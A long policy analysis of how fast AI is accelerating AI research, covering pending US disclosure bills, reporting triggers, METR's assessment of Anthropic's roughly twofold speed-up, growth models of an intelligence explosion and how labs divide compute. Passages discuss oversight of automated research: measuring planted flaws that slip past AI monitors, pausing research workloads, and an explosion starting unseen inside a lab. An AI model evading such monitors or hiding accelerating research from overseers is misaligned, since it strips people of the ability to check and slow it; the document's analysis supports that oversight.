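None of this legislation has moved quickly. The FRONTIER Act also dates from July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session on the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

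Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for regulation in October that include a federal testing role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (November 26, 2026) reports that Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January. Bills that don't pass by then have to be reintroduced.

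### When should a lab have to tell someone?

The most useful distinction among the disclosure proposals is what triggers a report: a set date, an accident, or a lab's decision to start using a model.

Stix and colleagues want companies to write a system card before internal deployment, as they now do before release. It would describe the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards, and go to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. For Mythos Preview, the first notice would have come at least six weeks earlier. The card would have contained little after only 24 hours of checks, but officials would have learned from it that the model's abilities had worried the company, which is arguably what they most needed to know.

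They also suggest that the government offer companies access to energy and help with security in exchange for this information. American players in Two Moonshots proposed giving labs much the same things, apparently without asking for system cards in return.

METR's 2025 proposal involved less paperwork. Before training a model, labs would forecast its capabilities, and they would at least test it for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. They would publish their rules for deciding whether to continue, and disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly. An official would know what a company had promised, but would not necessarily hear when it had reached the next step.

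Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking companies over time. CAISSI would quickly set up a task force to write a common standard for reporting how much of their AI research, including checking and decision-making, companies have handed to AI agents. Companies could then report directly and confidentially to the government, with independent assessors checking the figures. This would come closer than any other proposal to measuring the research speed-up, although the share of work done by AI is not a measure of how fast research is progressing.

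AI 2040's Plan A goes furthest, because it makes all AI research public. That would almost completely solve the problem of warning time, but it would require a treaty between the United States and China.

If a government mainly wants warning, a short notice when a company begins wide internal use of a model looks better than a long quarterly report. The notice would reach officials while they could still ask questions, and the company would know exactly when it was due. Quarterly reports remain useful for slower changes that can't be traced to a single model, such as agents doing a growing share of research. Incident reports can't serve either purpose because they are filed only after a failure.

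### Secrets, rivals and unreadable reports

A government can learn a good deal about an unreleased model without learning how it works. Companies will object that these models are trade secrets, and often they are, but the date when staff began using a model, its scores on standard tests and an estimate of how much it speeds up research would reveal little about the training method. METR compares this kind of disclosure to the way security researchers report software flaws to the people who can act on them, without necessarily announcing them to everyone at once.

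SB 53 protects secrets by letting companies redact parts of what they publish. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But the company chooses what to redact, and what it most wants to hide may be what officials most need. Confidential reports reduce this problem because the company has less reason to redact them. However, they leave the public dependent on officials, and CAISI's recent troubles are a fair reason to want someone else to read the reports too.

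The risk of leaks to rivals is more serious. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. A report that one lab had automated most of its research would show a foreign intelligence service where to look, and might frighten a rival government into the kind of drastic action that RAND describes in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". Each additional reader increases the risk, which is a good argument for short reports and few recipients. It is a weaker argument for telling nobody, because a determined rival may know more about a lab than the lab's own government does. Chinese spies are already inside OpenBrain while the American government is still relying on the company's assurances.

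The last objection is that officials would not understand the reports they received. The players in Two Moonshots and in the European exercises struggled to understand one claim from one company, and a regular flow of reports could make this problem worse. Each lab currently chooses its own measures. Some of these, such as the number of hours that agents work for each hour of human work, track activity and are weak evidence of progress. An agency with $10 million a year would struggle to check them against a company's internal records.

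A common standard would help, particularly if it included results that officials could understand without knowing how a language model works. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both a company's AI monitors and its human reviewers. An official could see that missing one flaw in ten is worse than missing one in a hundred. The Transportation Security Administration tests its airport screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.

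The independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would also supply expertise that the government lacks. But the companies would choose and presumably pay them, as public companies pay their auditors, and a verifier that sent the government too many warnings might lose its client. The drafters evidently anticipated this, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

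## How much can AI speed up AI research?

At Anthropic, the lab that outsiders have studied most closely, progress by October 2026 was probably a little less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Some researchers think it could become ten times as fast. That would require AI to take over all of the research, and the number of AIs doing it would then have to grow quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. There is little evidence on whether it would grow that quickly.

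### How the feedback loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could speed up AI research. Its co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI gets better at research, a lab in effect gains a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI, which enlarges the staff again. The paper concentrates on software because a lab can put better software to work almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

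If AI systems matched top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands.

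Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because people in any field make the easy discoveries first. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. A bigger staff also duplicates more work, and some problems have to be solved in order.

Data may run short too. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, labs have partly got round this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. It is less suited to biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

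Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process could be at most ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

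Training runs also slow research, since the longest take three months or more. At ten times the present pace, a lab would make a year's progress in about five weeks, so it couldn't wait for a new run to finish before making the next improvement. It could keep improving a model it had already trained, or find ways to train with less computation. Nobody knows how much progress either method would allow.

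### When research accelerates and when it fades

Chan and colleagues borrow a model from the economics of innovation. A is the quality of a lab's software, roughly how much AI the lab gets out of a given set of chips. It grows at a rate g, which depends on the amount of research effort, E:

g = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

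While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the lab can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

g = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more to the research staff than it takes away in easy discoveries, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1 the pace stays the same, and if r is below 1 it falls.

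Suppose that λ is 1 and r is 1.5. Then β is two-thirds, and g rises with the cube root of A. Suppose also that efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every six months, which is about 11.6% a month, compounded continuously. After t months the pace will have multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.0385 × t)

where 0.0385 is a third of the starting rate. The pace doubles after 13 months and reaches ten times its starting level after about 23. By then the software is 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. Most of the acceleration comes late, so an observer who checked after a year would see research going less than twice as fast and might reasonably conclude that nothing drastic was under way.

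If r is 0.8 and everything else stays the same, progress slows. After 23 months the pace has fallen to about 60% of its starting rate, and after almost three years it has halved, even though the lab can by then run 16 times as many AI researchers. A lab can therefore automate all of its research and keep adding AI researchers without an intelligence explosion.

The value of r determines whether research accelerates, but not how soon. If λ were a half and β a third, r would still be 1.5, but research would take 47 months to reach the tenfold pace instead of 23. A scenario writer who gives a value for r and a date for the explosion has also assumed something about λ.

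### How firm is the estimate of r?

Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, after which efficiency is doubling more than ten times as fast as at the start.

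This result holds only if AI already does all the research, r stays constant, and nothing, including compute and data, limits progress. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas r could be below 1, in which case research progress would fade.

The estimates of r also come from years when labs were buying far more chips while improving their software, and some software ideas help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when a lab trains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it doesn't. An analyst who credits software with gains that depended on more chips will estimate r too high for a period when the number of chips is growing slowly.

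Other errors could go either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research staff by counting the people who had published papers in an area, which is only a rough proxy for the work done. Their figures also track how efficiently labs train models, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Most estimates could be too low because they leave out improvements that labs make after pretraining. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

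Economists have tested the formula on growth of a few percent a year, and it becomes unreliable at high speeds. In the example with r at 1.5, it gives an infinite pace after 26 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The tenfold figure is good evidence that an intelligence explosion is consistent with what we know, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is. Chan and colleagues think that AI doesn't yet contribute enough to set one off, but that newer systems are getting close.

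### How much of the work AI does

Labs publish more about how they use AI than about how much it helps. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, including agents that help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though to varying degrees.

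These descriptions can't be ranked, because each company chooses what to count. Chan and colleagues call the reporting incomplete and uneven, and want governments to require standard measures.

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, and did not regard that as inevitable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

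A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of fast research, partly because coding is only some of the job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes between two roles. Research engineers write code, run experiments and fix faults, while research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. The report found that AI was most useful for engineering. One company employee had used it to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. How much these environments improved the next model depends on their quality.

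Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would increase research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly substitute for the other work, the researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa concluded that the true factor was plausibly above two, but others at METR disagreed.

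How much AI can speed up AI research depends heavily on how far code can replace thinking. If it can't at all, even instant coding would at most double a researcher's output, and nobody would have a use for eight times as much code. So either the extra code partly replaces other work, or much of it has little value. One commenter on Kwa's post thought that easier coding let a team test more product ideas but didn't make it any better at finding good ones.

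Staff surveys are no more reliable. Anthropic published a survey result suggesting that Mythos Preview had made its employees about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question the employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it.

METR had similar objections to a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR found the survey's sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that its earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR thought Anthropic had overlooked a larger issue, that AI could speed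 up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. If it had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. An official with only that report would have been in the same position. In its updated review, METR still noted that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

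### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement of progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward in November. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

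The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration AI had caused. It concluded that on well-specified tasks (those with a result a computer can grade), the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

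The public part of the case depends mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many benchmarks. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from this index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent jump look bigger than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the jump could be real.

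METR credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had played a larger part when it began in late 2025. Both can be true if people made the first advances and the resulting models then sustained the faster pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" there.

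The acceleration is hard to see from outside the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An agency that tested only the models companies sell could therefore have missed the acceleration.

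### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Estimating r would require much the same data.

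Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so nobody outside the company knows what the check would have found.

There are other reasons for caution. METR disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the team also had internal disagreements. None of this is an obvious reason to think the estimate is too high. A group worried about losing access would, if anything, have avoided a conclusion that embarrassed the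 company.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

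The difference mattered because two is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official reading the public report would have concluded that the models had not yet reached the threshold, when the evidence supported the view that they were reaching it at about that time.

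A British parliamentary committee has since asked about the redactions. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz had already urged the US Congress to subpoena the company. Legislators can hardly judge whether the redactions are justified without seeing at least some of the removed material.

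### Faster researchers and faster progress

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI is making individual researchers far more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

A lab's progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If these matter about equally and AI speeds up only the researchers' work, that work has to speed up by the square of Cotra's estimate, or four to nine times.

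Even that is only enough to start the acceleration. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is ten times, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated about 12, but these are self-reports of the kind that METR and Redwood Research distrust.

She compares a tenfold gain to each researcher having ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate. This explains how employees can honestly report enormous gains while the company's models improve only twice as fast, so a scenario writer who used the employees' figure as the pace of progress would overstate that pace about sixfold.

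Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company says in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The estimated speedup is 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so no current measurement can settle who is right. Governments that waited for a lab to announce that it had crossed the threshold of exactly two would be relying on a difference too small for anyone to measure.

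### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025, CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a private discussion. Toner and colleagues describe two groups among the participants with strong views. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

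The two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not bring them together. People with either set of assumptions would predict the same figures for some time but interpret them differently. One example is the rise from 1% to 26% in the share of work that Anthropic's AI completes with little supervision. Someone who thinks research is mostly a matter of running many experiments quickly will conclude that the lab is a quarter of the way to full automation, while someone who thinks progress depends on a few people's judgement about what to try will conclude that it has automated the easiest quarter.

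Despite this, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparing now. Toner and colleagues also warn that one could begin secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside it. They want better data on automation, even though it might not settle the argument, because outsiders now rely almost entirely on information that companies choose to disclose.

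METR's later findings are evidence against the view that AI would speed up research only a little by 2026, which was held even by some people who took the prospect of an explosion seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the workshop report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The findings are much weaker evidence against the view that progress will level off later. A lab could double its pace by automating engineering and then stall because the remaining work needs scientific judgement. METR's observation that AI still can't contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training is reasonably consistent with that possibility.

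It is also consistent with the opposite outcome, in which AI takes over the remaining work next year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. Todd's forecast extends a trend in activity, while the extrapolation Cotra describes assumes that each gain leads to the next, which is true only while r, or something like it for partly automated research, stays above 1.

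### Speed-ups a scenario writer can defend

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for several quantities. The figures below look inconsistent because they measure different things.

| Speed-up | What gets faster | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.6, with 1.7 as the central figure | AI progress as a whole at Anthropic in late 2026 | METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and central estimate of 1.9, with 80% of the acceleration credited to AI |
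| 2 to 3 | Improvement of algorithms at Anthropic | Cotra's calculation |
| About 10 | The work of Anthropic's researchers | Cotra's calculation |
| 10, about 17 months after full automation | Improvement of software at any lab | Chan and colleagues' model, with r at about 1.4 |

A writer can defend any figure in the first row for Anthropic in a scenario set in the present. The limits of the range are approximate, because the 80% is METR's guess and might not hold at both ends. *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, and on that measure the central figure of 1.7 becomes about 2.4. No outsider has studied another lab in the same depth, so a writer who gives a rival the same speed-up should present it as an assumption.

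For a scenario set a year or two ahead, the range is much wider. The speed-up could stay near two, or shrink, if the remaining research is hard to automate or r is below 1. It could also reach ten, but a writer who uses that figure should say when AI took over all the research and what value of r the scenario requires. If full automation came at the end of 2027, as in Todd's extrapolation, Chan and colleagues' 17 months would put the tenfold pace in the spring of 2029. It could come sooner if the lab was already working well above its old pace when AI took over the last tasks.

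Speedups far above ten times are much harder to defend. In the example with r at 1.5, the pace goes from ten times to fifty times in about two months, but this happens just before the formula gives an infinite answer.

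## How does the division of computing power affect the pace?

A lab can speed up its research without buying more chips by shifting compute from its customers to research. How much faster the research would go depends on whether extra AI researchers can make progress without extra experiments. Limited evidence suggests that they can, up to a point. Few people outside the lab could see such a shift in compute while it was happening.

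### Where a lab's compute goes

The training run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of a lab's compute. Research also needs compute for experiments, synthetic data, AI agents and models that the company never releases. Safety work needs compute for its own experiments, agents and tests, and customers use the rest.

Running research agents and serving customers are both inference, which means running a model the lab has already trained. A lab can therefore switch chips between the two fairly quickly. Pretraining is less flexible because it takes months of planning and needs dedicated hardware, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

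The most detailed estimate for a leading lab is dated, as it covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Final runs took roughly 7% of the total, other research and development two-thirds, and inference just over a quarter.

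The estimate relies on documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. OpenAI spread some research costs over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many; it chose two. The customer figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spends to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026) calculated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs probably have a larger share of the actual computing than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

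By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share had fallen from nearly three-quarters, but OpenAI's total compute had more than quadrupled, so its research compute had roughly tripled.

The size of the final training run can mislead even more. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion. An official who tracked only final runs would have missed that increase and thought OpenAI's research effort was shrinking.

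Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides newer figures. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This headline total doesn't show how much of the compute served customers. None of these estimates separates out safety work either, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of that split.

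### Why counting a country's chips is not enough

Security analysts usually count chips by country, which makes sense for export controls but is little help in understanding research. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power each lab uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and SpaceX, which has its own lab, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but outsiders don't know how many their frontier labs use. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's use at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

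Suppose one country has 10 million chips. Its leading lab uses a tenth of them and devotes a fifth of those to research, or 200,000 chips. A rival country has only 2 million chips but gives half of them to a single lab, which devotes half of those to research, or 500,000 chips. The rival's lab therefore has two and a half times as much research compute, even though its country has a fifth as many chips.

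### What happens when a lab moves compute

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 20 for final training runs, 40 for experiments, 10 for research agents and 30 for customers, with safety work spread across the first three uses. It then moves 20 units from customers to agents, which triples the number of agents.

If agents and experiments matter equally, the pace of research might be proportional to the square root of agents times experiments. Before the move this is √(10 × 40), or 20. Afterwards it is √(30 × 40), or about 34.6, so research goes 1.73 times as fast. (Cotra's estimate of researchers' productivity at Anthropic also gave their work and experiments equal weight.) At the other extreme, the extra agents may be useless without more experiments. They would then just wait for chips, and research wouldn't speed up.

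*AI 2027*, which has a supplement on compute, seems to fall between these extremes. Under the square-root rule, OpenBrain's split in June 2027 (6% of its compute for running Agent-3, 25% for experiments) would be a mistake, because dividing the same 31% evenly would make research about 27% faster. The split makes more sense if experiments matter more than agents. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to agents to the power a, times experiments to the power 1 − a. A lab then goes fastest when it divides its compute between them in the ratio a to 1 − a. If OpenBrain's ratio of 6 to 25 is the fastest, a is about one-fifth, and tripling the agents alone makes research only 1.25 times as fast.

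That value of a is back-calculated and assumes that OpenBrain chose the split purely for speed. It is still useful for comparing ways to spend the 20 units.

| How progress depends on agents and experiments | All 20 units to agents | 4 to agents, 16 to experiments | All 20 units to experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| They matter equally | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Experiments matter four times as much | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
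| Neither is any use without more of the other | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The middle column is the same in every row because agents and experiments both grow by 40%. A lab that didn't know which assumption was right could keep its existing ratio between the two and still go 1.4 times as fast. A scenario writer could safely use the same figure if the lab in the story is willing to give up two-thirds of the compute it uses for customers.

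### Do experiments have to keep growing?

It is harder to say what happens if AI keeps improving while the number of chips stays the same, as a software-only intelligence explosion would require.

Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth the size of the lab's largest training run. Software that makes training twice as efficient halves the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But it also makes the next large run effectively twice as big, so an informative experiment has to be twice as big too. With a fixed supply of chips, the lab can't increase the number of informative experiments it runs, however good its software gets. Chan and colleagues cite work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests, on limited data, that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion in this case.

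Alternatively, small experiments may remain informative. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. Labs could also favour approaches that need less compute, or look for better algorithms without running experiments.

Small experiments can understate the advantage of a new design. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report a comparison of the transformer with an older design at two scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at the smaller scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A lab that had run only the small test would still have chosen the transformer, but it would have underestimated the advantage by a factor of about four. The same lab might have discarded an idea whose advantage is slight at small scale but grows with compute.

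METR found a speed-up of about 1.7x at Anthropic and no obvious bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence that agents are useful without a matching increase in experiments. But Anthropic's spending on compute had nearly quadrupled in a year, so its agents probably had many more chips for experiments as well. Data from a lab that ran many more agents but the same number of experiments would be a much better test, and nobody has published any.

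For a single shift like the one in the example, the evidence favours a speed-up of more than 1 but less than 1.73. Agents can still choose better experiments and catch faulty ones before they waste computing power, though each additional agent probably helps less. For many doublings of software efficiency on the same chips, the evidence is mixed, as Chan and colleagues also conclude, and they say more data is needed to settle the question.

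### What a lab would give up

Moving a fifth of its compute away from customers would cost a lab a lot of money. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If half of that compute served customers, as it did at OpenAI the year before, each dollar spent on that half brought in about four dollars of revenue. Moving a fifth of all compute away from customers would then reduce revenue by roughly $4.6 billion a quarter. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could cut its least profitable customers first.

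Anthropic could afford to lose revenue for a while. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), although it had committed to spending more than $540 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believed this might consider success worth a few quarters of lost revenue.

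### Who could see the change or stop it?

A lab's managers are in the best position to see how its compute is divided and to change the division. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to chips across several cloud companies, so its managers should be able to do both.

Cloud suppliers can partly see how a lab uses its computing power. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs and may put their own needs first. They could therefore reduce a lab's total supply, which gives them more power over its research than most governments have. But a supplier may struggle to tell whether a busy chip is serving a customer or running a research agent, since both are inference. Suppliers may also see less in future, because Anthropic has started leasing data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, with $125.2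 billion in rent over five years, to depend less on companies that compete with it. Outside partners will manage those sites.

Investors see revenue and total costs, so they would eventually notice disappointing sales if a lab shifted a lot of computing power away from customers, but they would have trouble distinguishing the shift from weak demand. At Anthropic, they also couldn't easily reverse it, because a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust elects most of the directors.

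Customers might notice before investors do, through slower service, tighter limits or higher prices. Any of these could also mean the product has become more popular.

Current reporting laws don't require labs to disclose how they divide their compute, so governments have little right to that information. IFP, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, wants the American government to prepare to influence how labs divide it. In a report from August 2026, IFP responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to "pace" automated AI research. It suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift compute and staff toward serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety work. IFP concedes that the government lacks the institutions to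 coordinate this.

IFP's proposal is roughly the worked example in reverse, so its success depends on the same disputed question. Suppose the lab now uses 30 units of computing power for agents and 40 for experiments, and the government persuades it to move 20 units from agents back to customers. If agents and experiments matter equally, research slows to 58% of its previous pace. If the extra agents were only waiting for chips, research doesn't slow at all, and the government would have to limit experiments instead. An official planning to slow a lab down would need to know beforehand which of these was true.

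Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. Such a pause would leave a lab's customers unaffected only if the operator could tell research from other work.

### Reporting how compute is divided

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that labs measure how they divide compute among pretraining, two later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and outside customers. They would watch for internal inference growing faster than inference for customers. Growth in both may only mean that the company is getting bigger, but growth in internal inference alone may mean that AI is taking over more of the research. In the worked example, the ratio of agents to customers goes from 1:3 to 3:1, a change that would be easy to notice.

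Most of the data should already exist, because labs track compute closely to control costs. They would mainly need software to label each job by its purpose. But a rival could learn a lot from the results, including how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. Many labs stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. IFP would rather have labs publish the breakdown, but doesn't want a law that forces them to.

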